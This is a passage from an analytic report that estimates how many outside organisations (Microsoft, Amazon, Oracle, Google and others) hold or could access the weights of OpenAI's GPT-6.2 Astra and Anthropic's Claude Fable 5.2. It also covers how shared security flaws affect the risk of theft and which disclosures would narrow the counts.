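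The loose set is the best starting point for the calculation, because its members either have usable weights or could get them. Ashby's chance of a loss is zero until Tamarind delivers its copy. Brandt's is very small but not zero, because the key could leak later. The calculation should also include the developer, which the count leaves out. If Tamarind's own chance of a loss is 3 percent and it has two partners at 1 percent each, the total is 4.93 percent, most of which would remain if it had no partners.

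#### When the chances aren't independent

Hosts often run the same operating systems, buy chips from the same makers and hire the same repair firms, so one flaw can expose many of them. RAND gives the example of WannaCry, a 2017 attack that infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries through a flaw in widely used software. Such a flaw is expensive to find, but an attacker can then use it against more targets at very little extra cost.

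The formula tends to overstate the risk when holders share flaws and each holder's p already includes those shared causes. For the eight holders at 1 percent each, it gives a 7.73 percent chance of at least one loss. If their entire risk came from one flaw that they all share, either all eight would lose the weights or none would, and the chance would be only 1 percent. If no two holders ever had a loss in the same year, it would be 8 percent, so the formula's figure is close to the top of the range.

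Combining the separate risks p for each host understates the total risk if the estimates of p leave out causes that the hosts share. For example, someone might estimate p from each host's guards, staff and passwords but overlook the company that supplies software to all eight. If there is also a separate 1 percent chance of a flaw in that software that exposes every host, the total risk rises from 7.73 to 8.65 percent.

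The chance of at least one loss also leaves out how much a thief gets. A flaw in a cloud service that hosts several developers' models could expose all of them at once, which is much worse than losing one.

Holders' risks are also linked because thieves choose their targets. If Denholm improves its security, a thief may try Garnet instead, which lowers the chance of theft at Denholm but raises it at Garnet. The developer's overall risk would then fall by less than Denholm's.

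### Sites, copies and people

A count of organisations tells a developer how many outside companies it has to trust and negotiate with. Other decisions need different counts.

An inspector needs to know how many sites hold the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that monitoring all use of a model requires monitoring every place that runs it. The paper suggests keeping the weights in a small number of locations, such as the data centre where the developer trained the model and perhaps a few others. This plan would fail if a single cloud company kept the weights in forty data centres, but it might still work if five companies shared two buildings.

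The number of sites also determines the cost of protecting the buildings. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities that could protect models against the most capable states. They would have limited outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends them for uses such as national security and emergency response. A developer could afford to build a few of these far more easily than to rebuild every data centre that serves its customers.

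The number of copies matters most when the developer wants to delete a model, because it has to account for every copy. In the risk formula, however, 400 copies on one company's servers should not count as 400 independent holders, because the same administrators, software and locks protect them all.

The number of people with access to the weights affects the risk of insider theft and stolen passwords. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted that weights couldn't be secure unless the number fell to something like the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND thought that interfaces that prevent copying would ease the conflict.

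The European code of practice, published among the *AI Act Documents*, asks developers to keep a register of devices and locations and, separately, to limit the number of people who can reach the weights through interfaces without special protection against copying. A company could have thousands of staff who use a model every day but only a dozen who can reach the weights this way. If it cut the dozen to six, the risk from insiders would probably fall, but the number of organisations, sites and copies would stay the same.

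## A worked count for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models

OpenAI replaces its best model every few months, so a count has to specify the version as well as the date. GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers on 3 September 2026. OpenAI released a successor on 17 November, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes it as the company's new frontier model for the hardest projects.

The main count is for GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December 2026. Much of the best evidence concerns GPT-6 Astra, and one row of the table depends on whether that evidence also applies to GPT-6.2. The outside organisations that might hold the weights are Microsoft, Amazon, the companies that rent computers to OpenAI, and government sites.

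### Who runs OpenAI's models on Bedrock

Amazon sells OpenAI's closed models through Bedrock. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 became generally available there on 1 June 2026, according to AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026). GPT-6 Astra followed on 8 September, five days after its launch.

Together, the two companies' documents show that AWS runs these models. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) credits the Bedrock inference engine, which is AWS's own software, with the performance, security and scale that customers need. AWS's technical page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, also lists an address on Mantle, the engine whose machines AWS's engineers supposedly can't sign in to.

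According to the Bedrock manual, the Bedrock team runs the deployment accounts and model developers can't get into them. AWS makes no exception for OpenAI. Amazon (2026) also tells customers that they can use GPT-6 Astra without agreeing to share data with OpenAI, as one would expect if OpenAI's staff can't see the servers.

OpenAI's own account, published on 1 December during AWS's annual conference, described its models as "running on Bedrock" and did not claim that OpenAI operated them there. Nothing in it suggests that AWS made a private exception to its general rule, though AWS could have done so. Amazon therefore had both physical custody of GPT-6 Astra and operational access to it. The evidence for this is technical documentation.

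#### Which Astra is on Bedrock

It is less clear whether Amazon also has GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI wrote on 1 December that developers can build with "Astra and our other frontier models" on Bedrock, but gave no version number.

GPT-6.2 had been the current Astra for two weeks by then, so a reader would naturally assume OpenAI meant that version. But OpenAI gave version numbers for other models in the same statement. It said customers could already use GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, and that GPT-6.2 Cyber was "coming soon" to Bedrock, so the 6.2 models evidently don't all reach Bedrock as soon as OpenAI finishes them.

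AWS doesn't appear to have announced GPT-6.2 Astra either. Because AWS announced the previous Astra within a week, this is some evidence against Amazon having custody of the new model, but not proof. Amazon's custody is still probably somewhat more likely than not, though the evidence doesn't confirm it.

#### Customers and regions that add no holders

Some ways of using OpenAI's models on Bedrock could be mistaken for extra copies. Customers can set up OpenAI's own applications, ChatGPT Work and Codex, to use GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock. Their employees then get answers from a copy that AWS runs, so an application's brand doesn't reliably show who hosts the model.

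JPMorgan Chase uses OpenAI's security models on Bedrock to test its defences, and has only query access to them. OpenAI and AWS also plan to send engineers to work inside customers' "own AWS environments". Those environments contain the customer's data and programs, while the model stays in the Bedrock team's account.

AWS let customers using one of its two addresses for GPT-6 Astra choose between processing within the United States and processing anywhere in the world. The American option likewise shows that at least one copy was in the United States, but not which data centre held it.

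AWS made a more precise promise for two smaller models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna models now available on Amazon Bedrock* reported in August that AWS would process Indian customers' requests on servers in India, so copies of both models must be there when they handle those requests. This adds a country where the models are held, but the host is still Amazon, and the promise does not cover Astra.

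### Microsoft's place in all three sets

Microsoft is the easiest partner to classify, because its licence covers OpenAI's models and products through 2032 and GPT-6.2 Astra is a product on sale.

Microsoft (2026) announced on 17 November that GPT-6.2 Astra was generally available in Foundry on Azure. Microsoft's documentation and InfoQ's report indicate that Microsoft itself runs OpenAI's models in Foundry, which matters because a Foundry listing alone would not prove custody of the weights. Microsoft also reported results from its own tests of the model in Foundry.

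None of the general evidence names this version, so Microsoft's operational access is less certain than its licence. But the arrangement has continued from one model to the next. Microsoft began offering GPT-6 Astra in Foundry on launch day, at first to a limited group of customers. Microsoft would probably have mentioned any change in who runs the service for 6.2. The evidence is enough to confirm Microsoft in all three sets.

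### The companies that rent computers to OpenAI

OpenAI runs its models itself for ChatGPT and for developers who buy from it directly, largely on rented machines. Its most prominent known suppliers are Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Cerebras, as well as Microsoft and Amazon, but it has others.

- Oracle supplies the cloud at OpenAI's first Stargate data centre, in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the site was already running on it.
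- CoreWeave, which rents out NVIDIA processors, had signed contracts with OpenAI worth up to $22.4 billion by the same month.
- Google joined OpenAI's published list of suppliers for ChatGPT in July 2025, as CNBC reported at the time.
- Cerebras, a maker of unusually large AI chips, agreed in January 2026 to provide 750 megawatts of capacity over several years. OpenAI released a small, fast coding model on its chips a month later.
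- Amazon agreed in November 2025 to rent OpenAI $38 billion of capacity over seven years. This is separate from Bedrock, and any models on those machines would be under OpenAI's operation.

All of these arrangements are older than GPT-6.2 Astra. A supplier might run only OpenAI's smaller models or its research experiments, or most of its machines might still be under construction. Cerebras, for example, has certainly run one OpenAI model, but that is little evidence of whether it runs the largest.

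Oracle has the strongest case for being counted. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra in its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 processors at "its Stargate site in Texas", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If the site was Abilene, machines in Oracle's cloud held the plaintext weights during training, but OpenAI has planned more than one Stargate site in Texas. The run also produced the older Astra, and OpenAI could have moved or deleted the files since.

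For Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Cerebras, "possible" therefore means that the company has a contract under which it could hold this model. The label isn't based on a thorough search of the four companies' filings and manuals, and such a search could well confirm that one of them holds it.

A capacity contract is also no reason to add a supplier to the sets for legal right or operational access. Usually the supplier maintains the machines and OpenAI runs the software. Cerebras could be an exception, because its chips need specialised software and its engineers may be more closely involved, but this is a guess about how the company works, not evidence about Astra.

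### Government copies

The best-documented government copy of an OpenAI model is the copy of o3 at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Because the laboratory's announcement is about o3, it isn't grounds for including the laboratory in a count for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Government customers can also use OpenAI's models through Amazon. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) covers the two GovCloud regions, which AWS reserves for American government work and other sensitive uses. AWS runs Bedrock there too, so an agency that sends prompts through GovCloud has query access but no copy of the weights. The August launch did not include Astra.

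Government sites therefore add nothing to either count. This result is weak because a classified site might be unable to disclose that it has the model.

### The count for GPT-6.2 Astra

A dash in the table means the listed evidence gives no specific reason to include the organisation. OpenAI appears for completeness, but the totals exclude the developer.

| Organisation | Legal right | Physical custody | Operational access | Evidence grade | Source |
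|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developer | Developer | Developer | Company statement | OpenAI |
| Microsoft | Confirmed | Confirmed | Confirmed | Company statements and general technical documentation | Microsoft on the licence, Microsoft on Foundry |
| Amazon | Possible | Possible | Possible | Inference | OpenAI on "Astra", AWS on deployment accounts |
| Oracle | – | Possible | – | Inference | Capacity contract, and Axios on training in Texas |
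| CoreWeave | – | Possible | – | Inference | Capacity contracts |
| Google | – | Possible | – | Inference | OpenAI's 2025 list of suppliers |
| Cerebras | – | Possible | – | Inference | Capacity contract |
| Los Alamos | – | – | – | None for this model | 2025 announcement about o3 |

Amazon's legal right is entered as "possible". If Amazon runs GPT-6.2 Astra, it must have OpenAI's permission, but this count defines a legal right as an enforceable one, and OpenAI might be able to withdraw its permission at any time. OpenAI's December statement contains no licence terms that would settle this, so the entry would stay the same even if AWS listed the model.

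| What is counted | Confirmed count | Upper count |
|---|---|---|
| Legal right | 1 | 2 |
| Physical custody | 1 | 6 |
| Operational access | 1 | 2 |
| In at least one set | 1 | 6 |
| Strictly usable weights | 0 | 2 |
| Loosely usable weights | 1 | 6 |

The count for strictly usable weights is zero, despite Microsoft's three confirmed entries, because Microsoft might run Astra only as a sealed service, with OpenAI approving any change to it. That would not meet the strict definition. Microsoft's broad licence makes such an arrangement unlikely but does not rule it out.

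Microsoft does meet the loose definition, because it owns and runs the servers and could try to take the weights from them.

### What changes if the two Astras are one model

These totals treat GPT-6.2 Astra as a new model, which may be wrong. Under the counting rules, a fine-tuned version is the same model as the original. Microsoft wrote that the 6.2 models "build on their predecessors", which could mean that OpenAI continued training from GPT-6 Astra's weights or that it trained a new model with similar methods.

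If OpenAI continued from the old weights, Amazon's copy of GPT-6 Astra counts as a copy of the same model. Amazon's custody and operational access are then confirmed, whichever version OpenAI meant on 1 December.

| Set | Two separate models: confirmed to upper | One model: confirmed to upper |
|---|---|---|
| Legal right | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Physical custody | 1 to 6 | 2 to 6 |
| Operational access | 1 to 2 | 2 to 2 |

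The upper counts stay the same because they already included Amazon. A count for GPT-6 Astra at the end of September, when it was OpenAI's best public model, gives the same figures as the right-hand column. On 5 September the public evidence would have confirmed only Microsoft, although AWS must have received the weights before it opened the service on 8 September.

It makes more sense to treat the two as one model when judging the risk of theft, because a thief who took GPT-6 Astra from Amazon would have a model released only eleven weeks before the newest one.

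Lowering the standard of evidence would have a much larger effect. Treating every capacity contract as proof of a copy would confirm physical custody for all six companies, including Amazon, which both rents machines to OpenAI and runs Bedrock. The confirmed count for physical custody would rise from 1 to 6 without any new facts about Astra, while the counts for legal right and operational access would stay at 1.

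### Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic's closest equivalent is Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026. Developers pay the same price for both (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and only approved organisations can use Mythos. The two therefore count as one model, and organisations approved to use Mythos get query access, not the weights.

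Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as cloud companies that sell Fable 5.2. Their roles beyond selling it may be quite different.

Amazon is the only partner whose custody and operational access are well documented. AWS has offered Fable 5.2 on both Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS since the day of release, according to Libnanews' *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), which drew on AWS's technical sheet. Only Bedrock requires Amazon to store and run the model.

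TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives the model's Bedrock identifier, which begins with "global". AWS uses that prefix for requests it may process anywhere in the world, so the identifier doesn't help determine which countries have copies.

Microsoft (2026) announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in Foundry on the same day. If Anthropic runs the new version on its own infrastructure, as it did with earlier Fable and Mythos models, Microsoft can sell Fable 5.2 without storing it. But Microsoft might have a copy if Anthropic has extended Azure hosting to Fable or runs the model on other machines it rents from Microsoft.

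Google may belong to all three sets. It sells Fable 5.2 through its cloud and supplies Anthropic with a great deal of computing capacity. But neither AWS's rules for Bedrock nor a model's listing in a sales catalogue can show who operates Claude on Google's service.

SpaceX very probably has some Claude weights at Colossus, but neither it nor Anthropic has named the models there, so we can say only that SpaceX might hold Fable 5.2. The case for counting Nscale and Lambda, from which Anthropic plans to rent chips, is the weakest. The rule that puts CoreWeave in OpenAI's upper count also puts them in Anthropic's, but some of their machines may not exist yet.

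| Organisation | Legal right | Physical custody | Operational access | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Possible | Confirmed | Confirmed | Technical documentation for Bedrock |
| Google | Possible | Possible | Possible | Sale through its cloud, capacity contract |
| Microsoft | – | Possible | – | Sale through Foundry, capacity contract |
| SpaceX | – | Possible | – | Capacity contract |
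| Nscale | – | Possible | – | Planned capacity |
| Lambda | – | Possible | – | Planned capacity |
| Confirmed count | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| Upper count | 2 | 6 | 2 | |

Leaving out Nscale and Lambda would lower the upper count for custody to 4.

#### Whether a partner has a licence like Microsoft's

None of the arrangements described so far gives an Anthropic partner a published licence comparable to Microsoft's licence from OpenAI. Amazon and Google need permission to sell Claude, and Amazon needs permission to run it, but the services they offer don't show how far those rights extend. The Colossus contract is evidence against a comparable licence there, since Anthropic keeps its ownership and intellectual property rights.

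The zero for legal right is provisional, because the exhibits to Anthropic's October stock market filing could include a contract with Amazon or Google that contains a licence. Those exhibits are the first place to check, although companies often black out the most sensitive clauses.

### Equal totals, different partners

For both models, one organisation is confirmed to be in at least one set, and up to six may be. A headline with those numbers would be accurate but would leave out most of what matters about each developer's partners.

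OpenAI's one confirmed partner, Microsoft, has a licence through 2032 and a copy of the model it can run. Anthropic's one confirmed partner, Amazon, can run Fable 5.2 but has no confirmed right to it beyond whatever the Bedrock contract allows. If either partnership broke down, Microsoft could keep using OpenAI's model under its licence. Amazon could probably keep running its copy of Claude too, at least for a while, but might have no legal basis for doing so.

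The order of the confirmed counts also differs. For GPT-6.2 Astra, legal right, custody and access are tied at 1, whereas for Fable 5.2 legal right comes last, at 0. A difference of one organisation is too small to support a general conclusion about the two companies. If the two Astras are one model, legal right comes last for OpenAI as well. The upper counts have the same order for both developers, with custody far ahead, because many companies rent out computers and few get to run someone else's flagship model.

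The two upper counts total 12 possible holders but only 9 different companies, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google appear in both lists. Amazon matters most for shared risk, because the documents place both GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 on Bedrock. The two developers' models are in separate accounts there, but a flaw in the underlying software, or a dishonest administrator with broad enough permissions, could expose both.

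### Disclosures that would narrow the counts

Most of the uncertainty comes from a handful of missing facts. Each could turn a possible entry into a confirmed one, or remove it.

| Missing fact | Who could disclose it | Entries it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Which version of Astra is on Bedrock | AWS or OpenAI | Amazon's custody of and operational access to GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Whether OpenAI built GPT-6.2 Astra from GPT-6 Astra's weights | OpenAI | The same two, if the answer is yes |
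| Which suppliers' machines store or run each model | OpenAI and Anthropic | Custody at Oracle, CoreWeave, Google, Cerebras, SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda |
| Who operates Fable 5.2 on Google Cloud, and on whose machines | Google or Anthropic | Google's custody and operational access |
| Where Fable 5.2 runs when customers buy it through Foundry | Microsoft or Anthropic | Microsoft's custody, if the answer is Azure |
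| What rights the hosting contracts grant | Amazon, Google and the developers | Legal rights to both models |
| Who can approve software updates and the release of keys | Microsoft and AWS | Whether either holds strictly usable weights |

The version number on Bedrock would be the easiest to publish. AWS already gives customers exact model names because their programs need them, so stating which Astra version it offers would not help a thief.

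A list of suppliers by model is more sensitive, since a thief could use it to work out where to look. Developers could give the list to a regulator or an outside auditor, who could then publish only the totals. Developers that have signed the European code of practice should already have most of the information in their register of devices and locations. A published total of, say, four hosts for GPT-6.2 Astra would replace a range of one to six without naming any host.
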